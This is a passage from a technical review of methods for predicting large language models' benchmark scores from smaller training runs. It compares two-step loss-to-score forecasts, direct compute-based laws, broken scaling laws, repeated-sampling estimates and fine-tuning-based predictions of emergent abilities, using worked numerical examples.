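| Gadre and colleagues | 24 | General web text | 0.05% to 2.9% of the average error rate |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 3,800 | Task loss | "Only slightly" too low, no figure given |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 80 and 200 | Task loss | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 and 10 | Text from five domains | Up to 5% and 10% of each score |

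The errors are hard to compare because some are percentages of the score and others are percentage points. A 10% error on a score of 60% is 6 percentage points. The ladders also differ in compute. Chen and colleagues' ladder used about 23% as much compute as their 7-billion-parameter target, mostly for a single 3-billion-parameter model. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder used 3.2% as much compute as their smaller target and 1.3% as much as their larger one.

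Chen and colleagues' larger error on the 13-billion-parameter model may come partly from their loss law, which predicts loss from compute alone. They trained the models in their ladder on about 180 tokens per parameter, but this model on only 97.

### Single tasks and averages

Gadre and colleagues predicted an average because single tasks were much less predictable. They started from 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points above chance, which excluded MMLU. Their forecasts of the average for the 6.9-billion-parameter model were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% with three training datasets. But on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%. If 30% of the model's answers were wrong, an 82% miss would be about 25 percentage points. Lourie and colleagues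 found regular scaling on only a minority of the tasks in this collection.

The 0.05% result must be partly luck. If the average error rate were 40%, it would be a miss of 0.02 percentage points, well below the sampling noise of such benchmarks.

Bhagia and colleagues also measured how accurate each step was. For their 7-billion-parameter target, the next table gives the error in the predicted loss, the error in the score predicted from the model's actual loss, and the error of the full forecast. All are percentages of the true value.

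| Benchmark | Predicted loss | Conversion alone | Full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| WinoGrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

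The team left BoolQ and WinoGrande out of the main test because results on both benchmarks were noisy. The full forecast for BoolQ looks good only because the errors in its two steps cancelled out, so a backtest that checks only the final score can make an unreliable method look accurate.

The curve that converts loss to score is shallow for CommonsenseQA. With the published constants, a loss error of 0.03 near the middle of the curve changes the CommonsenseQA score by only 1.4 points, compared with 2.7 points for MMLU and 7.0 for HellaSwag. HellaSwag's forecast was accurate because the loss law happened to predict its loss almost exactly.

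On ARC Challenge, the full forecast was more than 10 points too low for both target models, apparently because the fitted loss law flattened too early while the real models kept improving. The law's exponent for model size is 0.79, compared with 0.23 on MMLU, so its parameter term is nearly zero by 1.3 billion parameters. Going from there to 13 billion lowers the predicted loss by only 0.04 on ARC Challenge, but by 0.13 on MMLU.

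Meta's forecast for the same benchmark was much better, despite an extrapolation factor of 3,800. Its largest ladder run had five times as much compute as Bhagia and colleagues' largest, which would help. A very strong model can also be easier to forecast, because the conversion curve flattens again near the ceiling. In the invented example, an error of 0.03 at a loss of 0.5 moves the score by only one point. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows this forecast for only one benchmark, so it is weak evidence that the method generally works for extrapolations this large.

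Forecasters can sometimes spot an unreliable conversion before the target run. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model varied over its last ten saved versions. Across the ten benchmarks, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the conversion. Without WinoGrande, the extreme case on both measures, the correlation in their figures falls to about 0.3. The check can therefore identify a very noisy benchmark, but it is of little use for the others.

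When the ladder used 0.1% of the target model's compute instead of 3.2%, the MMLU error rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Using larger ladder models reduced the errors more than training them for longer did.

Bhagia and colleagues later used the same ladder for an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters, at an extrapolation factor of almost 600. The errors were larger, but the less noisy benchmarks were again easier to predict.

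### Which loss to use

Because accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options, Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss based on the correct option's share of the total probability given to all the options. When calculated from the models' actual outputs, this loss predicted accuracy slightly better than task loss did, with an average error of 2.75% instead of 3.6%. But when the loss also had to be predicted, the MMLU forecasts were off by 9.0 and 10.4 points for the two target models, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 points with task loss.

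This loss is hard to use because it varies so little between models. On PIQA, which has two options per question, it is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for a model with 83% accuracy. A very small error in the predicted loss therefore causes a large error in the predicted score.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried using the loss on general web text. Averaged over their figures for each task, the error was about 2.0 points for the smaller target and 3.5 for the larger, lower than with task loss. On ARC Challenge, the error fell from 10.4 and 11.1 points to 0.9 and 2.5. However, it rose on MMLU and HellaSwag, whose results are the most reliable because they have more than 10,000 questions each. They recommend task loss as a general rule, since web text may resemble these benchmarks more than it resembles a new one. Eight tasks and two closely related target models are too little evidence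 to show which loss is better.

Researchers also disagree about whether to use loss at all. Bhagia et al. and Chen et al. found that forecasting scores directly from compute was less reliable than the two-step method. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found direct forecasts more accurate and attributes the difference to compounding errors in the two-step method.

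### Finding the top of the conversion curve

Each of the four teams needed information from above the bottom of the curve. Gadre and colleagues added a model with 1.4 billion parameters to the five they had used for the loss law, which increased the compute used for the fit elevenfold. Without that model, the error in their best forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than any run in the ladder but had a different tokeniser and data mixture. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial point with a loss of zero and a score of 100%, to stop the fit from breaking down on noisy tasks.

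Chen and colleagues used saved versions of the ladder models, kept only those that scored at least 5 points above chance, and fitted a straight line from loss to score. Because the line has no floor or ceiling, it gives scores below chance for the smallest models and would exceed 100% at a low enough loss. Fitting it also requires ladder models that already score above chance. MMLU was not among the six benchmarks in their main test. To forecast the 13-billion-parameter model's MMLU score, they used saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model.

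Bhagia and colleagues could forecast MMLU scores from small models only because of the question format they used. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each possible answer, without listing the options in the prompt. In the more common format, the prompt lists the options and the model replies with a letter. Their small ladder models did no better than guessing in that format, so their scores showed no trend to extrapolate to larger models.

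In the two target models, accuracy on questions with lettered options jumped during training, after about 300 billion tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and 170 billion in the 13-billion-parameter one. In each model, the jump came at nearly the same time on every task. This would be unlikely if the models were learning each subject separately, and it fits the suggestion by Zhao and colleagues that models suddenly learn the answer format.

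Bhagia and colleagues predicted the final MMLU scores in this format to within 0.4 points by fitting the conversion curve to versions saved after the jump. These versions came from the first half of the smaller target run and the first quarter of the larger one, so a developer could use such a forecast to decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start it.

### Why the link between loss and score can shift

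General loss is an average over many kinds of text, so two models with the same general loss can score differently on a benchmark. One might predict science articles better than the other and casual conversation worse. If its task loss on a science benchmark is 0.8 and the other model's is 0.9, their scores on the invented conversion curve above are 73% and 63%. The link between general loss and score found on the ladder may therefore not hold for a target run with a different data mixture.

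Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, measured this effect with 528 small models trained on six datasets, from educational web pages to computer code. They found that the loss on one kind of text predicts the loss on another through a shifted power law:

L_task = K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_task

E_train is the lowest achievable loss on the training data, and E_task is the task loss of a perfect model of that data. K and κ are fitted constants. All the quantities on the right except L_train depend on the training dataset. A model trained on web text and one trained on code therefore approach different minimum losses on code, however large they become.

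On benchmark questions, κ was often below 1, which means that each equal reduction in training loss lowers the task loss by more than the last. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that the relevant parts of the training text are rare, so models learn them late.

To test how much the choice of dataset matters for larger models, they also trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on each dataset, using about 20 times the compute of the largest small run. When they assumed that a new dataset would give the same task loss as a familiar one, their loss predictions were off by an average of 9% on HellaSwag, 11% on two parts of MMLU and 25% on ARC Easy. On the invented curve, an 11% error at a loss of 0.9 changes the score by about 11 points.

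A few small runs on the new data can correct much of this error. With eight such runs and a large model already trained on another dataset, the best loss-to-loss method reduced the error to 1.2% on HellaSwag and 10.2% on ARC Easy. But one version of the method was off by 23% on the humanities part of MMLU. On the science part, a simple curve from compute to loss did slightly better than either version. These are errors in the predicted loss, before any conversion to accuracy.

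*LLMs on the Line* (2025) also finds that the training data mainly determines these relationships. If two models have the same training data and a similar training loss, their results on other tasks match closely even when other parts of the training setup differ. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore reuse a conversion curve with more confidence.

Lourie and colleagues, however, describe the link between pretraining loss and scores as "far from absolute". For example, on questions with lettered options, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models followed different curves from task loss to accuracy, although they had the same training data, so Bhagia and colleagues had to fit each model separately. Their ladder models had shared one curve when the questions did not list the options. The format of the test can therefore affect whether a conversion curve carries over to a larger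 model.

### Choosing a data mixture

Developers can also use two-step forecasts to choose the training data. Chen and colleagues extended FLP to mixtures of general text and code, and called this version FLP-M. It predicts a separate loss for each of five domains, then uses a small neural network to convert these losses into a score. They fitted it mainly to models with up to 1 billion parameters, plus one with 3 billion, and tested it on 3-billion-parameter models trained on other mixtures and on one model with 7 billion.

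Most errors were below 10% of the score, but those on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, were 20% to 30%. Scores on that benchmark rose from below 12 to above 28 between 1 and 3 billion parameters, where the ladder had too few models. When the mixture stayed fixed, FLP-M did worse than the original method because the five losses moved together, so separating them added sources of error but no information.

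The best mixture can also change with model size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, found that going from a small model to a large one lowered the loss on mathematics by 2.4 times as much as going from the small model to a medium-sized one. On general knowledge, the ratio was 4.3. Large models thus gained more from their extra size on knowledge than on mathematics. Their law, CAMEL, makes the loss depend on the mixture and the model size together:

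L = C₀ + sum over domains of K_i / (w_i^(a_i) × M^(b_i))

Here M is the number of parameters, w_i is the share of domain i in the mixture, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The domains are inferred during fitting, so they need not match the developer's categories. An S-shaped curve then converts a weighted sum of more than 200 validation losses into each benchmark score.

Li, Gu and Zhang fitted CAMEL to models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million were active for each token. They then used it to choose the data mixture for the later part of training a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The chosen mixture averaged 53.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for a mixture that people had selected by trying many recipes on the target model. The best competing mixture law reached 52.6%.

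The lead of 0.6 points over that law is too small to be convincing. CAMEL's mixture scored three points higher on HumanEval, where the standard error at this score is almost four points, and lower on both mathematics benchmarks. Its lead over the human choice is larger and shows that CAMEL found a good mixture, but it doesn't show that the predicted scores were accurate.

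## Forecasting the score directly from compute

A direct forecast fits one curve to the benchmark scores of small models as a function of compute and extends it to the compute of the target run, without first predicting the loss. This removes one source of error, but the fit can use only models that already score above chance.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

An early and well-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company registered a forecast of its results on HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The law it fitted was

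average of −ln(pass rate) = a / C^k

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and a and k are fitted constants.

Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives a different result from averaging the pass rates themselves. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average score is 50%, but the average of the two logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. A developer who correctly forecasts the average logarithm therefore still does not know what share of the problems the model will solve. Problems that a small model never solves are also unusable, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

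OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers one group of 23 problems, on which the forecast was very accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted. An advance forecast with an extrapolation factor of at least 1,000 is still unusual, but this one covers a single model, and OpenAI published detailed results for about a seventh of one benchmark.

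### A law with two constants

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, applies a similar law to the benchmark score itself:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of items the model gets right, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The law uses the logarithm of the average instead of the average of the logarithms, so it predicts the score directly and still works when some items are unsolved.

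Two scores are enough to calculate a forecast by hand. Suppose one model scores 20% at 10^20 FLOP and another scores 40% at 10^21. The values of −ln Q are 1.61 and 0.92, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.57. Repeating the multiplication gives the rest of the table. The last column shows the results if noise lowers the second score to 37%.

| Compute (FLOP) | −ln Q | Score | Score if the second measurement is 37% |
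|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.61 | 20% | 20% |
| 10^21 | 0.92 | 40% | 37% |
| 10^22 | 0.52 | 59% | 54% |
| 10^23 | 0.30 | 74% | 68% |

A three-point error in the ladder becomes a six-point error at a hundred times the compute. With more than two runs, the errors partly average out.

On a logarithmic compute axis, the law describes an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a score of 37%. Changing A only shifts the curve sideways, while α sets the steepness of the whole rise, so a score that starts rising slowly must also approach its maximum slowly. With the numbers above, going from 1% to 90% takes almost seven orders of magnitude more compute.

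The exact-match example with ten-token answers follows this law exactly, because −ln Q is ten times the loss per token and the loss is a power law without a floor. A benchmark whose items vary in difficulty need not follow it. On the invented benchmark with easy, middle and hard items, a law fitted to the scores at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP predicts 56% at 10^22, where the true score is 42%. Krajewski and colleagues present their law as an empirical regularity and do not explain how it relates to item difficulty.

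The law also assumes that a model with unlimited compute would get every item right, although many benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. The paper includes a version with a lower ceiling. In the example above, a ceiling of 95% lowers the forecast from 74% to 73% at 10^23 FLOP and from 91% to 88% at 10^25 FLOP.

### Correcting for chance

The curve starts at zero, while guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the Apple team therefore rescales the score before fitting:

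Q′ = (Q − chance) / (1 − chance)

Rescaling scores so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100% turns a score of 40% on a four-option test into 20%, and 55% into 40%. The forecasts of 59% and 74% in the table correspond to raw scores of about 70% and 81%. To find the chance level, the team averaged the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10^17 FLOP.

The correction makes the fit very sensitive to scores near chance. In the invented example from the two-step method, the ladder runs score 27% at a relative compute of 1 and 36% at 10. The direct law predicts 61% at 370, where the true score is 63%. But if noise changed the 27% to 26%, the prediction would rise to 68%, and if it changed the 27% to 28%, the prediction would fall to 56%. Krajewski and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting only runs that score at least five points above chance. In this example, that rule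 would leave one run, too few to determine the law's two constants.

### Results on twelve benchmarks

The Apple study comprises 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to about 350 billion tokens. For the main test, the team used 20 training tokens per parameter. They fitted the law to runs with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of larger models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest of those runs.

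The next table gives the average error in percentage points, including for a more flexible "broken" law with six constants. WebQS and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, SciQ contains science questions, and LBPP contains programming problems.

| Benchmark | Law with two constants | Broken law |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 |
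| ARC Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LBPP | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.5 |

An average error of two points is good, especially since the average includes written answers and code as well as multiple choice. But a small error in points can be large relative to a low score. On LBPP, where the models solved only about a tenth of the problems, an error of 1.5 points is 13% of the score. The twelve benchmarks also don't include MMLU, the source of much of the argument about emergence.

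The ladder was also very dense. The fitted runs at 20 tokens per parameter add up to roughly 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, almost nine tenths of the compute of the largest target run. That is reasonable for a study of scaling laws, but no developer would spend that much compute on a forecast, and a sparser ladder would average out less noise.

The team trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, to see whether the law depends on the training data. These models stayed at chance on mathematics and code, for which C4 has little suitable text. On the eight benchmarks where scores rose more than ten points above chance, the same formula fitted well with new constants. A developer who changes the data mixture therefore has to refit the law, and a benchmark that looks predictable with one mixture may stay at chance with another.

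### Other training lengths and repeated attempts

The law in C holds only for a fixed number of tokens per parameter. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues borrow the form of the Chinchilla law, without its floor:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

If both terms are 0.3, the model scores 55%. Training it on unlimited text would remove the second term and raise the score to 74%, but only a larger model could score higher than that. The team tested this version on runs that were larger than those used for fitting or had 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. The average error was 1.8 points, or 6.4% of the score, compared with 0.9 points on the fitted runs.

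A third version predicts pass@k from the compute C and the number of attempts k:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C ln k

Here α is negative, because more compute lowers −ln Q. For a fixed amount of compute, −ln Q is a power law in the number of attempts. If a model solves 30% of problems in one attempt and 55% in ten, the values of −ln Q are 1.20 and 0.60. With a hundred attempts, the value halves again to 0.30, which means the model solves 74% of problems. The last term of the formula lets additional attempts help larger models more than smaller ones, as they did on HumanEval.

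Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to HumanEval results with up to 32 attempts from models below 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The average error on held-out results was 2.8 points, or 7.9% of the score. Their mathematical argument for the formula is weaker than the fit, because it replaces the true pass rate with a lower limit that can be far too low. For example, with a 30% chance of success per attempt and ten attempts, the limit is 15%, while the true value is 97%. The formula also predicts that enough attempts will solve every problem, which is false for any problem the model cannot solve at all.

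### Broken scaling laws

Some scores follow one trend for a while and then another, which a law with two constants cannot describe. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws with smooth bends, or "breaks". With one break the formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is a score or an error rate, and x is compute, model size or the amount of data. The constant a is the value that y approaches as x grows without limit. If y − a is plotted against x on logarithmic axes, the curve has a slope of −c₀ well before the break and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. The break is at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. Each additional break adds three constants.

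Setting c₀ to zero produces a flat stretch at chance followed by a rise, which is the shape of an emergent ability. If the slope changes sign at a break, the curve can also fall and then rise, as scores do on U-shaped tasks. With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, and some of the extra constants may be fitted to noise. A close fit to the ladder is therefore weak evidence that the extrapolation will be right.

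Suppose five runs, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, have true scores that follow the law in the first table, but the largest run scores 43% by luck instead of 40%. A law with two constants misses some of the points slightly and predicts 77% at 10^23 FLOP, where the true score is 74%. A version with a sharp break at the fourth run passes through all five points and predicts 82%. If the break is halfway between the fourth and fifth runs, the curve still passes through every point but predicts 87%.

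Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by fitting curves without the largest few runs of the ladder and checking which curve predicts those runs best. They also warn that seven model sizes are often too few for an accurate extrapolation, because results vary with the random seed.

In their own tests, the broken law extrapolated better than four simpler formulas on 15 of 20 language curves. Ten of these curves were benchmark error rates, all for one model with 262 million parameters trained on increasing amounts of text. The broken law was the most accurate on seven of the ten, but on a unit-conversion task its error was about seven times that of the best formula. In the Apple results, the broken law and the simpler law were each more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, though the difference on SciQ was under 0.1 points. The evidence does not show that either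 law is generally better, but Krajewski and colleagues found the simpler one more stable when they changed which runs they used for fitting.

No formula can predict a sharp break that lies beyond the largest small run. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 random seeds for each amount of training data. The networks began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but the team could extrapolate the curve accurately only when they included results from runs with at least 720. Even in a noise-free simulation, they needed points at 415 or above. Repeating the small runs therefore reduces how far past the break the data must extend, but does not let a forecaster predict the break from smaller runs alone.

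### Direct and two-step forecasts compared

Krajewski and colleagues also made two-step forecasts from their runs, using either a straight line or an S-shaped curve to convert loss into score.

| Method | Average error, share of the score | Average error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, two constants | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| Direct, broken law | 2.7% | 2.0 |
| Two-step, S-shaped curve | 6.4% | 4.7 |
| Two-step, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 |

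They attribute the difference to compounding errors, which is plausible because the conversion curve magnifies errors in the predicted loss.

The paper describes these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but for both direct laws they equal the averages for only five multiple-choice tests: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. Over all twelve benchmarks, the two-constant law's error is 4.7% of the score, rather than 2.0%. The two-step curves also matched the fitted runs less closely on average than the direct curves did, so some of their disadvantage may come from poorly suited curves, which a different loss law or conversion might improve.

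The extrapolation was also short, only a factor of 6.7, and the largest fitted models already scored well above chance, which is the easiest situation for a direct forecast. The team repeated the comparison with lower cutoffs, down to 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and counted a forecast as successful if its average error was below 10% of the score. The direct laws succeeded with much smaller fitted runs than the two-step methods needed. This supports the main result, although each average includes many models only slightly larger than the cutoff.

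Bhagia et al. and Chen et al. reached the opposite conclusion. The length of the extrapolation might explain this for Bhagia et al., who extrapolated by factors of 80 and 200, but not for Chen et al., whose factors were 5 and 10. Both teams had far fewer completed runs than Apple, which would hurt a direct fit more, because a two-step forecast can also learn the conversion from saved versions. Xu et al., at a third laboratory, fitted a single exponential curve to each whole benchmark and had an average error of 3.1 points at a factor of about 27. This suggests that Apple's two-point error is somewhat optimistic for longer extrapolations.

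All of Apple's models also share one architecture and training recipe. The study does not cover models that use only some of their parameters for each token, or any training after pretraining.

### Choosing between the two methods

The direct law is the better first choice when several small models score clearly above chance, the training recipe stays fixed, and the target run is perhaps ten times the size of the largest of them. It also suits code and other written answers, where many different outputs can be correct, so the loss on one reference answer may predict the score poorly.

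The two-step method is better when most of the ladder is within a few points of chance, because the task loss may already be falling there. The forecaster then needs larger models from elsewhere to fit the conversion curve, and if no model scores above chance, neither method is enough by itself. The two-step method also makes it easier than a direct fit does to find the cause of a bad forecast, since the developer can check the predicted loss and the conversion separately. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong options, and fitting a direct law means assuming that the effect of this probability will continue along the same curve.

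The direct and two-step forecasts can use the same ladder of small models, so making both requires no extra training. Comparing them is useful because most forecasts come without an uncertainty range. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most fitting methods return only a single curve, and Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that their own forecasts lack ranges. If the direct forecast is 74% and the two-step forecast is 66%, the developer should treat the score as uncertain by at least eight points. Agreement is less informative, because both forecasts depend on the same small models and would miss the same change in trend if it appeared only at larger scale.

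## Forecasting when every small model scores near zero

Direct and two-step forecasts both need some models that score clearly above chance. On a hard benchmark, a ladder of small models may contain none, and a few lucky successes give very little information about the target run.

Suppose two small models each answer 1,000 questions. The first gets one right, and the second, which has ten times the compute, gets three right. The two-constant law −ln Q = A/C^α then predicts a score of about 3% at 1,000 times the second model's compute. If both models had got two right, it would predict 0.2%, and if they had got one and six right, 12.5%. Chance alone could easily produce any of these pairs of scores. The fit also has to exclude any model with no right answers.

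Forecasts for real models go wrong in the same way. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The curve predicted a score of nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

Two-step forecasts have the same problem when no stronger models are available. On Delphi, a two-step forecast based only on the small models predicted almost no progress on GSM8K and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. Marin fixed the conversion curve by adding outside models, but the longer extrapolations still failed because small errors in predicted bits per byte became large errors in accuracy.

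### Sampling until the model succeeds

A model that fails all 200 questions of a test may still have a success rate of 1 in 10,000. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures such rates with a method called PassUntil. The model attempts a question until it has succeeded r times. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.

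At a true success rate of 1 in 10,000, each success takes 10,000 attempts on average. An estimate based on r successes has a relative error of roughly 1/√r, so getting the error down to about 10% requires 100 successes, or about a million attempts. Hu and colleagues set r to only 1 or 2 and capped attempts per item at 10,000 on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks. Their estimates for single hard items are therefore very rough. They are also too high on average, because an early lucky success produces a very high estimate. At the same success rate, the estimate r/K, where K is the number of attempts, averages about nine times the true rate when r is 1 and twice when r is 2. Averaging over more items does not remove this bias, but using (r − 1)/(K − 1) with at least two successes does.

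The team trained two series of models with 36 million to 2.45 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and text. They predicted the largest model's scores from those of the six smaller models, using the same kind of law as OpenAI and Apple but with model size in place of compute. They fitted the law either to the average score or to each item separately. The item-level version uses the task loss to estimate the success rate on items with too few successes. Date Understanding consists of questions about dates, and in Emoji Movie the model must name the film that a row of emojis describes.

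| Task and training data | True score | Forecast from the average | Forecast item by item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first item-by-item forecast missed by 0.05% of the true score, which must be partly luck, since the other three missed by 2% to 19%. An ordinary test with one answer per question would probably have given a score of zero on the last two tasks, so measuring a trend there is an achievement. But the target run used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, and no target model scored above 6%, so the experiment does not show whether the trend continues until the ability becomes useful.

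The rarer success is, the more compute it takes to measure. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so sampling T tokens from a model trained on D tokens takes about T/(3D) of its training compute. If an attempt takes 200 tokens, 100,000 attempts at each of the 41 Emoji Movie items require 820 million tokens. That is less than 1% of the training compute of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but 38% for the smallest model, which was trained on only 720 million tokens. Measuring a success rate a hundred times lower would take a hundred times as much compute.

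Rare successes can also be lucky guesses. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the original 50 Emoji Movie items because their film titles were common words, such as "it", and large models did no better on them than small ones. Massive sampling does not work for multiple choice, where guessing hides any small improvement. On some tasks, it produces no successes at all. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports that models fresh from pretraining typically never complete agentic coding tasks, which require a series of actions with software tools, however many attempts they get.

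Even a well-measured trend can change. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks with unusual patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, improvement sped up with model size more than the law predicts, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues prove that if each step of a task follows the law, the combined success rate improves more slowly than the law predicts, because the hardest step limits it. Tasks with several steps therefore do not explain the speed-up. They suggest that a network may contain several ways of solving a task. Suppose one method works 0.1% of the time in the smallest model, and another works one time in a million but improves faster. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln p by 0.9 for the first method and by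 0.6 for the second. After one such increase the success rates are 0.2% and 0.03%, so the first method still determines the score. After four they are 1.1% and 17%, but a forecaster with only the two smallest models would predict 1.1%. Hu and colleagues showed that curves of this kind fit their data, but they did not look for the two methods inside the networks.

### Fine-tuning on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, make small models better at the task instead of giving them more attempts. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples, in this case of the task itself. It lets weaker models start to succeed, and more examples lower the required strength further. The method extrapolates this effect back to almost no examples:

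1. Take six or more saved versions of a small model, all of which fail the task when they see only a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune each version on random subsets of the task's training data, from a few hundred examples up to the full set.
3. Fit all the results together with score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, where E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C. Here L is the pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which the score starts to rise.
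4. Set D to the number of examples in the ordinary prompt, such as five. E(D) is then the predicted threshold without fine-tuning, and the loss law gives the compute needed to reach it.

With the invented constants k = 0.02, α = 1.5 and C = 1.8, the thresholds are:

| Examples | Loss at which the score starts to rise |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.84 |

A small model whose loss falls to 1.95 by the end of training would pass the first three thresholds but not the last. The forecast gives only the point at which the ability appears, not the score of any larger model.

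The main test used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models. Snell and colleagues fitted the law to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model and found the true thresholds from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The predicted threshold loss was off by 0.022 on GSM8K, 0.041 on MMLU, 0.003 on CommonsenseQA and 0.064 on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

They counted an error of up to 0.1 in loss as a success. This is generous, because by the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 from its value at 10^22 FLOP takes about eight times as much compute. The errors on GSM8K and MMLU are equivalent to factors of about 1.5 and 2 of compute.

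Snell and colleagues then removed the later saved versions to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU and GSM8K, the earliest successful forecasts came from models with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. On the other two tasks, they came from models with about half. The fits were also fragile. Removing only the last saved version raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985. Using one random subset of each size instead of two raised the error to 1.557 or 0.035, depending on which subset they kept.

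The uncertainty ranges were too narrow. In the main test, the true threshold fell outside the 90% range on two of the four tasks. The ability appeared after the range on MMLU and before it on CoLA. Forecasting an ability too late, as happened on CoLA, is the more dangerous mistake for a safety team.

The paper also includes a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. It predicts that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to start succeeding, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion if the range is calculated another way. Nobody can check the forecast, because Meta did not train such a model.

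Fine-tuning takes little compute. The GSM8K forecast required 104 runs, not counting the search for good settings. Even if every run had made five passes through all roughly 7,500 training problems, at 250 tokens each, the total would be about a billion tokens, compared with the trillion used to pretrain the model. Data is the larger obstacle, because a new benchmark may have no training set. For MMLU, the team had to fine-tune on the test questions and measure scores on the separate validation questions.

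### Giving the model hints

Another approach is to make each question easier by revealing part of its solution. van Adrichem and colleagues describe the amount of help by a hint level H, where H = 0 is the original benchmark. They test three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution into the prompt, and H is the share of the solution that the model sees.
- Masking shows the whole solution but hides a random share 1 − H of its words.
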